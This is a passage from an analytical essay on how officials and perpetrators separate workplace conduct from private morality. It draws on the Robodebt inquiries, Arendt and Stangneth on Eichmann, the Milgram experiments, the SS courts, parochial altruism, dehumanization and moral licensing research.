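The argument also assumes that the procedure deserves respect from the people who lose by it. The Jews on J's trains had no say in the rules that put them there and no court in which to challenge them. The state had not used a fair procedure to decide their fate, so J could not appeal to one to justify obeying his superiors.

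Applbaum argues that officials must judge whether a policy is legitimate and just, although British civil servants often say that they should filter out their personal moral objections. He thinks this judgment will sometimes justify disobeying. But an official who hates immigrants could use the same freedom to sabotage a policy that helps them. Applbaum therefore rejects both the obedient servant and the official who does whatever he can get away with. An official who disobeys needs to consider who has the authority to decide as well as whether the decision is wrong.

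### Telling a duty from an excuse

MacIntyre gives no rule for distinguishing the examiner from the clerk with the handgun. One useful question is whether anyone else is dealing with what the role leaves out. The defence lawyer can set aside his client's guilt because a prosecutor, a judge and a jury are all considering it. The examiner can leave the winner's arrogance to his friends and teachers, and little harm will follow if they fail. But no one except the clerk was in a position to protect the gun's victim. In J's case, the officials who did know what was on the trains wanted the passengers dead.

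A legitimate restriction should also make sense to people outside the profession, especially those it harms. A judge can explain to the losing side why she ignored everybody's religion, but J could have told his passengers only that they were not his responsibility. The more serious the harm, the better the explanation needs to be, and the more often the person in the role should check that it is still true, because it may be more reasonable in some years than in others, as Sanson's appeal to the courts was.

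An argument that fails to justify what people do can still explain it. J was also a father and the treasurer of his sports club. Since he sincerely believed that his only duties at work were those in his job description, he could have run the trains without guilt, brought up his children with care and kept the club's accounts honestly.

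## Do officials and employees apply different standards at work?

MacIntyre invented his railwayman, J, so he could decide that J was sincere. Judging the sincerity of real officials requires evidence of what they knew and when. Several Australian inquiries have established this in unusual detail for a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A computer took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while she claimed benefits. Averaging would give her an income of $500 every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden $500 each time she claimed.

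She then had to prove the computer wrong, perhaps with payslips several years old. If she failed, the department raised a debt against her, even if its letter had never reached her. Officials had previously used their legal powers to get such records on people's behalf.

The scheme was unlawful. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the government recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, and mentions a link to a number of suicides. One former nurse, who had just finished maternity leave, found $11,500 missing from her bank account, although she had agreed to a payment plan.

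### Who knew what

Mulgan (2024) explains in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* that the Department of Human Services ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law behind it. In 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with that law.

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told Social Services officials in February 2015 that a revised proposal would not involve averaging. He deleted the references to averaging from the document and added a statement that the way of assessing income would not change. The Commission found that he knew averaging would be central to the scheme and that he deliberately misled the other department.

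Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, said that another senior Human Services official had given her a similar assurance in conversation. The Commission accepted that she probably believed it at the time. Several of her staff could see that averaging was still part of the proposal, and they kept warning Human Services for most of March. Human Services maintained that averaging people's income automatically whenever they failed to reply was no different in principle from what officials had long done as a last resort, after looking for better evidence. Eventually the staff, or someone above them, accepted this argument or stopped resisting it.

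A cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015, as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. Scott Morrison, then the minister, relied on his department's assurance that no new law was needed, and the Commission cleared him of corrupt conduct. Finn Pratt, who headed Social Services, later signed a letter saying the scheme was lawful. According to Riotact, he did so on the advice of his deputy, Wilson, who had not passed on the legal advice against it. The minister could therefore point to his department, the head of the department to his deputy, and the deputy to Human Services. Bandura describes this kind of divided responsibility, although here some of the people who relied on others had been misled.

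Wilson had at least one clear chance to ask more questions. When the government was planning to extend the scheme, an official who reported to her asked whether they should warn the minister that the law might need changing. She said no, because "the Government wants to do it". In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, asked Social Services about its earlier legal concerns. Wilson approved a reply that falsely implied Human Services had changed the scheme to address them.

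The Commission found that she meant to mislead the Ombudsman, which she denied. It applied the civil standard of proof in its findings against her and Withnell, and judged the admissible evidence too weak for a criminal case. The Ombudsman's own lawyers had concluded in a draft that the averaging was not authorised. The published report omitted that analysis, for reasons nobody has explained, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

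### How the officials saw their duty

The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) covers inquiries into 16 current and former officials. Twelve of them had broken the public service's code of conduct, on 97 occasions in total. All 16 had "impeccable professional reputations". When asked about ethics, they repeatedly cited their clean records, such as the security clearances they had kept and the purchasing decisions that had survived an audit. Very senior people blamed their peers, superiors and junior staff, and many said they had been too busy to look closely at the risks. Some argued that their duties as members of another profession came before the code, although the taskforce found no actual conflict between the two.

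Few of the officials seem to have asked whether the scheme was fair, rather than whether they could defend it on legal or policy grounds. This is the best evidence in the case that they applied a different standard at work. Most people would think it wrong to demand money from a neighbour based on a guess and leave the neighbour to disprove it. The officials were doing something similar to strangers, many of them poor.

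Role morality explains the deception less well. Mulgan calls lawfulness and truthfulness "bedrock" values for public servants, so an official who misleads an ombudsman breaks the rules of the role as well as those of ordinary life. If Withnell had sincerely believed his job permitted averaging without a new law, he could have defended it openly to Social Services, as some of his colleagues did. Hiding it suggests he expected Social Services to object.

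Fear and ambition may explain more. Renée Leon, a former head of Human Services, gave evidence about a culture of reward and punishment that could have kept senior officials quiet, according to InQueensland's *‘Reward and punishment’ public service culture under Morrison government* (2023). Wilson told the royal commission she was ashamed that she had lacked the courage to speak up, according to The Canberra Times' *Public servant ashamed about robodebt*. In saying so, she was judging her work by ordinary standards. However, she said it after the scheme had collapsed, when contrition was the natural response, and her statement is hard to reconcile with her belief in March 2015 that averaging had been dropped.

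Others in the same organisation took a different view. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, notes that Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, had reservations in 2014 because nobody had tested the proposal with lawyers or outside groups. Colleen Taylor, a front-line worker, raised her concerns inside the department in 2017. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service* quotes her as saying, "We should not be the ones stealing from our customers." Taylor had the same employer and code of conduct as the people who ran the scheme, but she described it in the same terms she would have used outside work.

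None of this shows that the officials were compartmentalizing. Their clean careers are evidence of good conduct at work, which is also where they did the harm, and the inquiries had no reason to examine how they treated their families or neighbours. Much of the wrongdoing may also have been carelessness. In 2021, a federal judge in the victims' lawsuit thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful.

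### Arendt's family man

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who had fled Nazi Germany, thought that devotion to private life could make people willing to do terrible work. In "Organized Guilt and Universal Responsibility" (1945), she argued that Heinrich Himmler had built his organisation far more on ordinary jobholders and family men than on fanatics or sadists. Such a man, she wrote, cared most about his wife and children's security. He would give up his beliefs and his honour for a pension, as long as nobody held him responsible for what he did. If his job required him to kill, he did not think of himself as a murderer, because he was not killing out of inclination.

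Her example was a captured paymaster from the Majdanek camp, whom a journalist had interviewed. He admitted that the camp had gassed people and buried some alive. When he heard that the Russians might hang him, he burst into tears and asked what he had done.

On Arendt's account, a man's love for his family is one of the causes of the harm he does, which explains how the two can coexist. Some evidence from other perpetrators fits this account. Heads of households were more likely to join the killing in one Rwandan community, and two of the men who refused to shoot at Józefów said they did not need a career in the police. But most of their comrades also had civilian jobs to return to and little to gain from the police. Arendt's argument also doesn't predict which family men will kill, since nearly all of them want security and most never harm anyone.

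### Eichmann in Jerusalem and in Argentina

Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, seemed the perfect example of such a man. Israeli agents captured him in Argentina in 1960, and Arendt reported on his trial. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she described a man with no obvious motive beyond his own advancement, who spoke in clichés and could not think from anyone else's point of view. She called this "the banality of evil".

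Eichmann claimed to have lived by Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy. He surprised the court by giving a roughly correct version of Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that one should act only on principles that could hold for everyone. He said he had stopped living by it once he was given the task of carrying out the Final Solution, because he was no longer master of his own deeds. If this was true, he had knowingly replaced his own standard with that of his office.

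The German philosopher Bettina Stangneth argues in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) that Adolf Eichmann was performing when he presented himself at his trial as a mere bureaucrat. She drew on his writings in Argentina and on the long interviews he gave there in 1957 to Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS. Eichmann told Sassen's circle that he had been both a cautious bureaucrat and a fanatical fighter for his own people. He said he would have been satisfied if they had killed all 10.3 million Jews they had counted. Hannah Arendt had seen only a small part of this material when she wrote *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963).

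Eichmann was also speaking to an audience in Argentina. Sassen and his friends were Nazi sympathisers, and Eichmann, a forgotten man living under a false name, had reason to exaggerate his importance. But his conduct during the war supports Stangneth's account. In Budapest in late 1944, when trains were no longer available, he had tens of thousands of Jews marched towards the Austrian border. The lack of trains would have given an official who cared only about doing his job an excellent excuse to stop.

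Stangneth's evidence is a good reason to reject Arendt's picture of Eichmann, but it does not refute her more general idea, because the Majdanek paymaster may have been what he seemed. The evidence also shows how easily a committed perpetrator can use the language of duty. A man who believed Eichmann's defence would have sounded much the same, so a perpetrator's own account of his role is weak evidence that the role motivated him.

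### Soldiers who are also medics

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because the researcher decides which role a person has in mind. In *Different Hats, Different Obligations*, Leavitt and colleagues (2012) studied people with two occupational identities, including United States Army medics, who are trained both to fight and to save lives. Medics prompted to think of themselves as medics were less willing to put a price on a human life than those prompted to think of themselves as soldiers.

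In real organisations, people choose their jobs and employers choose whom to hire, so we would expect soldiers and nurses to differ even if work had no effect on anyone. Such selection cannot explain this result, because everyone in the comparison did both jobs. Executives in MacIntyre's electricity study also gave different answers as parents and as managers, which suggests that people's roles affect the standards they apply.

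The medics were giving opinions, though, and people often act differently from how they say they would. Psychologists have also had trouble repeating many experiments in which a small reminder changes how people think, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Neither answer was plainly immoral, since an army or a hospital with limited supplies has to weigh lives against costs. A medic who does so when thinking as a soldier still has a conscience. The experiment is better evidence that a role changes what people consider than that it makes them willing to do what they would otherwise think wrong.

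### Milgram's volunteers

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram assigned volunteers from the public the role of "teacher" and told them to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test, raising the voltage each time. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. In one of the best-known versions, 26 of 40 men continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts, although many sweated, trembled and argued.

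Milgram explained this by what he called the "agentic state", in which a person sees himself as an instrument for carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feels responsible for what he does. He still has a conscience, but he now applies it to how well he performs his task. This would explain much of the dutiful official's behavior, and "the Government wants to do it" sounds very much like an expression of this state.

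The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher disagree. They argue that the volunteers continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the study's scientific purpose, an explanation they call "engaged followership". On their view, the volunteers still used their own judgment and thought they were doing something unpleasant but worthwhile.

The phrases the experimenter used when a volunteer hesitated are one piece of evidence for this. The first three asked him to go on or appealed to the needs of the experiment. Only the fourth, "You have no other choice, you must go on", was plainly an order. When Jerry Burger partly repeated the study in 2009, nobody who heard the fourth phrase continued. If people were simply submitting to authority, the clearest order should have worked best. But the experimenter used it only on people who had already resisted three times,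 so they may have been about to stop anyway.

Haslam and Reicher also cite Milgram's follow-up survey, in which 84% of the volunteers said they were glad to have taken part and many wrote that they were pleased to have helped science. By then, however, Milgram had told them that the learner was unharmed and that the research was important, so they had a reason to feel relieved and a flattering explanation of what they had done.

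Neither theory easily explains what happened when the experimenter left the room and gave his instructions by telephone. Only about a fifth of the volunteers went to the end, and some secretly gave weaker shocks than instructed while assuring him that they were following the procedure. These volunteers were evidently still concerned about the learner, which we would not expect in an agentic state. They were also ruining the data, which people committed to the science would be unlikely to do. They seem to have wanted to spare the learner without openly defying the experimenter.

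The taskforce's description of the Robodebt officials is closer to engaged followership than to obedience. The Australian Public Service Commission wrote of their "dogged pursuit" of a government priority, and said some were so focused on saving money by reducing welfare fraud that they became blind to the legal and ethical risks. Reducing fraud is a respectable aim, as is helping science. The two explanations suggest different remedies. An official who is merely obeying may stop when a superior tells him to, but one who believes in the goal needs to see how pursuing it harms other people.

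### How much does the role itself matter?

Milgram's volunteers all had the same role, yet their behaviour varied widely between versions of the experiment. When the teacher had to press the learner's hand onto a metal plate, 30% continued to the end. When two other teachers, who were actors, refused to go on, 10% continued to the end. Nobody reached the end when two experimenters gave opposite instructions. When someone else pressed the switch and the volunteer only helped with the test, 37 of 40 stayed until the end.

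The title "teacher" therefore explains little by itself. Compliance depended more on how close the victim was, whether anyone else objected and how directly the volunteer did the harm. Robodebt had the conditions that produced the most compliance in the laboratory. Senior officials never met the people who received the letters, most objections did not reach those officials, and a computer raised the debts. Taylor, who objected most bluntly, worked on the front line. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that senior staff at the agency spend time there too.

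A change of role probably does change how people behave, but mostly through circumstances such as whom they meet, what they are trying to achieve and whose approval they need. Role morality is therefore a weaker explanation of compartmentalization than it first appears. An official who took the same narrow view of his duties but had to collect each debt in person might well have behaved differently. We should also expect some people to behave badly outside work under similar conditions, for example as treasurers of clubs that are short of money and whose members all trust them.

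## How can a strict moral code leave outsiders unprotected?

A perpetrator whose moral code covers only his own group can apply the same standards at work and at home, because those standards never protected the people he harms.

### Decent to their own blood

Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, set out such a code for his generals in occupied Poland. In *Excerpt from Himmler’s Speech to the SS-Gruppenführer at Posen (October 4, 1943)*, Himmler (1943) said that an SS man must be "honest, decent, loyal, and comradely" to people of his own blood and to nobody else. He said that if 10,000 Russian women collapsed while digging an anti-tank ditch, he would care only whether the ditch was finished for Germany.

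Himmler then imagined a subordinate protesting that it was inhuman to make women and children dig the ditch, because the work would kill them. He answered that this man was murdering his own blood, since German soldiers would die without the ditch. This is a terrible argument, but it is a moral one, because it treats pity for Russians as a betrayal of people to whom the SS had duties.

Elsewhere in the speech, Himmler spoke openly about the murder of the Jews. He said most of his listeners knew what it was like to see 500 or 1,000 corpses lying together, and he praised them for enduring this and staying decent. He also said SS men had no right to take so much as a watch or a cigarette from the victims for themselves, and that anyone who took a single mark would die. The rule against theft did not protect the victims, because Himmler thought their property belonged to the Reich.

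A man could follow Himmler's rule both in Russia and at home, so he would not need the second self, or "doubling," that Lifton thought Himmler's speeches called for. The speech does suggest that Himmler expected some resistance. He would hardly have invented the subordinate's protest, or praised men for enduring the sight of corpses, if he had thought none of them felt anything for outsiders.

Many SS men also ignored the rule against theft. Himmler had put Oswald Pohl, the SS's chief administrator, in charge of handing the victims' property to the state, but Pohl was involved in corruption, according to *Law and Morality under Evil Conditions* (Pauer-Studer, 2012).

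### What the SS courts punished

The SS had its own courts from 1939, and in some ways they were stricter than ordinary courts. Pauer-Studer describes how the judges stretched the military offence of disobedience to cover nearly any breach of Himmler's orders. This let them convict an SS man for adultery, homosexuality, drinking too much or sleeping with a woman of another race.

In May 1943 the Supreme SS and Police Court tried Max Täubner, an SS officer whose men had killed thousands of Jews in the occupied Soviet Union without orders from above. The Holocaust History Project's *The Supreme SS and Police Court summarily states the Nazi policy* reproduces parts of the verdict. The judges held that he should not be punished for the killings themselves, because the Jews had to be exterminated and none of the dead was "any great loss". They condemned him for cruelty "unworthy of a German man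 and an SS-officer", for letting his men behave like a savage horde, and for taking photographs and showing them to his wife and friends. The court dropped the case against one of his men, who had torn small children from their mothers and shot them with a pistol, because he had acted on Täubner's orders.

The verdict on Täubner is better evidence of a parochial code than Himmler's speech, because the judges were deciding a case, not trying to inspire anybody. They objected to cruelty only because it degraded the men who committed it. But Büchler (2003), in *Unworthy Behavior*, considers the risk of publicity and embarrassment central to the case, and thinks Täubner might have gone unpunished if he and his men had not boasted and sent photographs home. The judges' talk of honour may therefore have been partly a pretext, but it still shows which reasons they thought other SS men would accept.

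### The judge who was shocked by a guardroom

Konrad Morgen, another SS judge, pursued corruption so persistently that Himmler dismissed him in 1942 and sent him to the Eastern Front. A year later Himmler brought him back to deal with theft in the concentration camps. Morgen's investigation at Buchenwald led to the arrest of its former commandant, Karl Koch, for embezzlement and for killing two prisoners without orders. A court sentenced Koch to death, and the SS shot him a week before American troops reached the camp.

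In the autumn of 1943 Morgen visited Auschwitz and learned how the gas chambers worked. He concluded that he could do nothing about those killings because Hitler had ordered them, which made them legal. His case against Koch had relied partly on a rule that only Hitler could decide whether an "enemy of the state" lived or died. The rule gave prisoners some protection from a murderous commandant, but only because it gave Hitler alone the right to have them killed.

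At a trial in Frankfurt in 1964, Morgen described his visit to the camp. He said his first real shock came in the guardroom. He had expected "spartan simplicity" but found SS men dozing on couches with glassy eyes after a night of drinking, while young Jewish women in civilian clothes served them potato pancakes. He found it hardest to believe that the guards and the women called each other *du*, the familiar form of "you". When he testified, he knew that the camp had gassed several thousand people the night before he arrived.

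Morgen seems to have cared about murder as well as manners. The Wire's *Ethics of a Nazi Judge* describes him as recoiling in horror from the extermination and asking himself what he could do. Morgen said after the war that he had prosecuted unauthorised killings to damage a system he could not attack directly, and that he had appealed to SS ideals because his superiors could not argue with them. He had an obvious reason to say so, but some of what he wrote during the war supports him. In a letter of March 1942 he asked for a transfer from occupied Poland, saying that a judge surrounded by so many revolting crimes would in time lose his "natural sense of justice". He also charged Koch under the ordinary German law against murder, which made no exception for prisoners.

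However, The Jewish Chronicle's *The only SS judge who brought Nazis to trial* reports that he kept defending the ideal of the SS for decades and condemned only the individuals who had "betrayed" it. Pauer-Studer thinks he moved easily between the outlook of an ordinary judge and that of a believer in the SS code. That seems right, and it makes him a less clear example of parochial morality than the judges who tried Täubner.

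Pauer-Studer also points out that the virtues Morgen valued, such as honesty and resistance to corruption, overlap heavily with those of ordinary morality. A colleague could truthfully have called him honest, brave and incorruptible, but no one could have inferred from those traits whether he thought a Jewish prisoner had a right to live.

Respect for orders can look much like a parochial code. In a transcript published by the Nuremberg Trials Project, a defendant agreed that the burning of synagogues in 1938 was "a shame and a scandal" because nobody had ordered it. He would not say the same of Hitler's order to kill the Jews, since it came from the head of state. This distinction suggests obedience, but he was not judging by orders alone, because he later conceded that killing women and children was deplorable while still maintaining that it was proper to kill Jewish men. The judges in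 Täubner's case excused him for killing without orders, which would make little sense if only obedience had mattered.

### Honour in the Sicilian Mafia

Criminal organisations can have strict internal rules too. When Italian police arrested the Sicilian Mafia boss Salvatore Lo Piccolo in 2007, they found a typed list of rules for members. A member had to keep his appointments, treat his wife with respect, leave his friends' wives alone and tell the truth when another member asked him for information. The organisation would not admit anyone who behaved badly or lacked moral values. Nothing on the list protected the shopkeepers who paid the Mafia extortion money.

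Mafiosi need colleagues who tell the truth because they cannot take each other to court, so a list like this does not show that they value honesty for its own sake. The protection was also conditional, and a member's betrayal could end it even for a child born into the group. In 1996 mafiosi strangled Giuseppe Di Matteo, the 14-year-old son of a member who had become a state witness, after holding him captive for more than two years.

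### Punishing cheats in Papua New Guinea

SS men and mafiosi are extreme cases, trained or selected for violence. *Parochial altruism in humans* (Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr, 2006) reports an experiment on whether ordinary people also limit their moral concern to their own group. The participants belonged to two clans in Papua New Guinea, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika.

Three people took part in each game. The first received 10 kina (the national currency) and chose how much to give to the second, who had nothing. The third received 5 kina and could spend up to 2 of them to punish the first, who lost 3 kina for each one spent. If the first player kept everything and the third spent the maximum, the first went home with 4 kina and the third with 3. The third player gained no money by punishing, so the amount he spent is a reasonable measure of how much he minded the unfairness. He decided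 in advance how much he would spend in response to each possible gift. The players knew one another's clans but not their identities.

The punishers protected victims from their own clan much more than victims from the other clan, regardless of which clan the offender came from. They would even pay to punish a fellow clan member who treated another member unfairly, but they were less willing to do so when the victim was an outsider. The players who divided the money seem to have understood this. They expected leniency from a punisher of their own clan, and they behaved unfairly more often when they had one.

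This is close to what we would expect from a parochial code, on a small scale. But the punishers only failed to protect outsiders, and the game gave them no way to attack the victim, so it cannot show that people who care less about outsiders are willing to hurt them.

### How kindness and hostility could evolve together

The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles proposed an evolutionary link between generosity to insiders and hostility to outsiders in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007). In their computer model, each person is either altruistic or selfish, and either hostile to outsiders or tolerant of them. The model works roughly as follows:

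1. Altruists pay a cost to help their group, so they leave fewer descendants than selfish members of the same group.
2. Hostile people lose the benefits of trading with outsiders, so hostility is costly too. Either trait would die out on its own.
3. People with both traits will risk their lives fighting for the group. A group with more of them is more likely to win a war.
4. The winners' descendants take over the losers' territory, which spreads both traits.

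Suppose fighters make up 60% of one group and 20% of another of the same size, or 40% overall. The first group wins a war and its descendants replace the second. Even if fighters lose three percentage points to their selfish neighbours in the meantime, they make up 57% of the new population. Without the war, their share would have fallen below 40%.

If the model is right, a man who makes sacrifices for his neighbours is often also willing to kill their enemies, and his kindness is part of what makes him useful in war. However, a simulation can only show that the two traits could have evolved together. Whether they did depends on how often early human groups fought and how many people died, which is hard to establish. Bernhard and colleagues also consider their own results puzzling for theories in which some groups wipe out others. And because the model is about people who risk their lives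 against armed rivals, it does not obviously explain why anyone would shoot villagers who cannot fight back.

### Do victims have to seem less than human?

Killing strangers face to face seems to require more than indifference. One common explanation is that the killer must first see his victims as less than human, which Bandura lists among his mechanisms of moral disengagement. The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai disagree. In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), they argue that people often commit violence because they feel morally required to, as when a man avenges his murdered wife. An avenger wants his victim to understand the reason for the suffering, which makes sense only if he thinks the victim has a human mind.

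*Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) reports five online experiments that tested this idea. In one, 363 Americans imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some were told they would receive $2 million for it, and others that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. Participants read about either "a man" or a 29-year-old named John who was ambitious, imaginative, high-strung and insecure.

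When money was the motive, people were more willing to hurt the anonymous man than John (4.64 against 3.90 on a seven-point scale). When the stranger had done wrong, the description made almost no difference (4.04 against 4.13). A direct test of the difference between these two gaps fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.086), so the results support Fiske and Rai less strongly than they seem to. John also had a name and a personality, so he may have been easier to picture, without anyone thinking the other man less than human.

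The other experiments gave similar results. People who saw less of a mind in Iraqi civilians were more likely to approve of drone strikes that killed them (the correlation between perceived humanity and approval was −0.34). There was no clear link for strikes on terrorists (0.11). Participants credited an immoral stranger with more of a mind when they imagined pricking him with a pin while he slept than when they did not imagine hurting him. FORRT's *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* lists one attempt to replicate the research, in 2024, which succeeded.

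In the most thorough reply, *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) pooled 120 studies with 128,022 participants. They found that people who openly rated a group as less than human were more likely to support violence against it (a correlation of 0.35). This held after they controlled for dislike of the group, but dislike barely predicted support for violence once they controlled for dehumanization. Most of those studies measured only mild dislike, so they also surveyed 3,773 people about hatred and disgust, in settings that included the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Dehumanization predicted support for extreme violence in all seven samples.

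Landry and colleagues questioned 1,180 participants who had placed a group well below "fully human" on a scale illustrated with the familiar picture of apes evolving into humans. About 59% said they meant it literally, although critics suspect that people who call their enemies animals are only insulting them.

To test for cause and effect, Landry and colleagues showed some Americans a news story and videos in which Russian soldiers expressed remorse for invading Ukraine. These participants dehumanized Russian soldiers less than a control group did, and their support for war crimes against those soldiers was 0.59 points lower on a seven-point scale. But people may also think that a remorseful soldier deserves less punishment, as Fiske and Rai would expect, and the experiment does not cleanly separate the two explanations.

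Much of the disagreement is over what "dehumanization" means, as Landry and colleagues acknowledge. Rai and his co-authors use the word for failing to see that someone thinks and feels, while Landry and his colleagues use it for openly denying that someone is fully human. A man can believe that his enemy plans, suffers and understands, but is still a lower kind of being. He may use his enemy's supposed inferiority to justify a moral duty to kill, if he thinks that such beings are dangerous and cannot change. In three studies of attitudes to criminals, Bastian, Denson and Haslam (*The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, 2013) found that people who felt more anger and disgust towards offenders also dehumanized them more (correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4). Moral outrage and dehumanization can evidently go together, at least when researchers define dehumanization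 broadly.

Himmler expressed both attitudes in his speech. He was indifferent to Russian labourers, whom he called "human animals" and valued only for their work, and he justified killing the Jews as a duty to the German people. The experiments offer limited evidence about which attitude mattered more to his men, because they measured opinions and imagined acts. *Dehumanization and mass violence*, a study of Nazi propaganda, notes that little evidence connects dehumanization to actual mass killings.

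### A perpetrator with nothing to feel guilty about

A man whose moral code protects only his own group has no reason to feel torn when he goes home after killing outsiders. The same code that tells him to work hard, keep his word and look after his children also permits him to kill outsiders, or even requires it. He needs no excuse for the killing, so he cannot be troubled by an excuse that fails. We should expect him to feel guilty if he cheats a comrade or discovers that a victim was one of his own.

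The idea of a strict moral code that leaves outsiders unprotected fits committed perpetrators such as Täubner and Eichmann better than it fits the many policemen and soldiers who were distressed by what they did. Some may only have been sickened by the blood, but those with moral doubts must have had a code that gave their victims some protection.

The account also does not fully explain why people killed their neighbours. Hutu and Tutsi in the Rwandan community of Tare had got on well and intermarried, so many Hutu must have treated Tutsi as insiders until shortly before the killing. A parochial code can explain why nobody protected the Tutsi once they counted as outsiders, but not how in-laws and friends came to count as outsiders so quickly, or why their neighbours attacked them instead of ignoring them.

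Historians could test the account by looking at how perpetrators treated outsiders away from the killing. During the war, millions of Poles and Soviet citizens did forced labour in Germany, many on family farms. A camp guard who set aside his conscience only at work would be expected to treat a Polish farmhand decently when home on leave. A guard with a moral code that covered only his own group would have had no moral reason to do so, even if he was gentle with everyone else in the household.

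## Does good conduct in one part of life license harm in another?

A perpetrator who believes that his victims matter might treat his good deeds as making up for the harm he does them, or as proof that he could not be doing anything very wrong. If this effect, called moral licensing, were strong, his kindness at home would be one of the causes of his crimes. A perpetrator whose moral code covers only his own group does not need this license, because he sees nothing to make up for after harming outsiders.

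### Credits and credentials

Licensing could work in two ways. In the first, good deeds may earn moral credits that a person later uses to offset bad ones. He still sees the bad deed as wrong but feels that his good deeds entitle him to it. Reimers, Lasarov and Hoffmann (2022), in *Moral-psychological mechanisms of rebound effects from a consumer-centered perspective*, imagine a sales representative who replaces car journeys with an e-bike and then feels free to choose meat more often in the canteen at work.

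Good deeds may instead provide moral credentials, which make the later act look innocent. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1971 observation that restaurants were more likely to turn away a Black couple who broke the dress code if they had already turned away a white couple. The earlier refusal presumably reassured the staff that they were only applying the rule.

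In theory, moral credentials work best when an act is ambiguous, because they require a plausible innocent interpretation. A doubtful entry in a company's accounts often has one, but shooting the people of a village does not. Moral credits could in principle offset any act until they run out.

### Hiring at Princeton

The best-known evidence comes from the second of three experiments in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001). In it, 132 Princeton University students chose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. One applicant was clearly the strongest, with the best grades and a degree from a prestigious college. This applicant was a white woman or a Black man for some students and a white man for the rest. The other four were always white men. More than 83% of the students picked the strongest applicant, so most of those in the first group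 had just chosen a woman or a Black man for the job.

The students then considered a second job. Some imagined running a cement company that needed someone to bargain with builders, and said whether the job suited one sex better. Others imagined being the chief of a rural police force whose officers told racist jokes and whose only Black patrolman had quit, and said whether the job suited one ethnicity better. On a seven-point scale with 4 as the neutral answer, students who had been able to pick a woman or a Black man favoured men or white people more than students who had not (4.8 against 4.4). The shift was small and the job was imaginary. The credential was also weak, since picking the best applicant hardly proves that someone is free of prejudice.

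The third experiment tested whether students were trying to impress the experimenter. Some students gave their second answer to a different experimenter, who did not seem to know about their first choice. These students favoured a white officer almost as much (4.8) as those who dealt with the same experimenter throughout (4.9), and more than students without credentials (4.2). This suggests that they were reassuring themselves rather than trying to impress the experimenter. However, only 30 students took part, across three conditions.

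### The registered replication

Xiao and colleagues repeated the second experiment online with 932 Americans. They published it as a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve the plan before anyone collects data, so publication does not depend on the results. In the police scenario, the effect was close to zero (0.02 to 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 for the original experiment as a whole). The effect reversed in the cement scenario, where people who had been able to hire a woman favoured men less than the others did, by 0.38 to 0.50 standard deviations.

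Xiao and colleagues also paired the female applicant with the police job and the Black applicant with the cement job, to test whether a credential in one domain licenses prejudice in another. This is the part of the study closest to compartmentalization. These participants' preferences did not differ from those of people with no credentials. Xiao and colleagues had expected credentials to work better within a domain than across domains, but found no support for that either. They treat these comparisons as exploratory because they had not chosen the sample size to test them.

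Participants without credentials favoured men and white people more than the Princeton students had, so a decline in prejudice since 2001 does not explain the failure. One reviewer suggested that hiring a woman reminded participants of the controversy over positive discrimination, and that they responded by insisting that sex should not matter. If so, the task may not have given them a credential.

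Monin and Miller's first experiment, in which students earned credentials by rejecting sexist statements, has replicated a little better. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) describes a replication with 3,134 people that found a licensing effect of only 0.15 standard deviations.

### How the evidence shrank

Psychologists used to be more confident about moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing a good deed. *When virtue leads to villainy*, an earlier review, called it "reliable, though modestly sized". *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) pooled the available studies and put the effect at 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, about 62% of people who had done a good deed would behave worse than the typical person who had not.

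The same analysis found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, a warning sign of publication bias. Licensing studies averaged about 130 participants per effect. With two equal groups, a study of that size reaches statistical significance only if it finds a difference of at least about 0.35 standard deviations, more than the pooled estimate. If journals mainly accepted significant results, the published average would be high even if the true effect were tiny.

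Several teams produced pooled estimates between 0.18 and 0.32 before correcting for this bias. Kuper and Bott applied two corrections. The first uses how results change as studies become more precise to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, and it gave −0.05, or essentially zero. The second estimates how often non-significant results go unpublished, and it gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first figure might be too low and the second too high.

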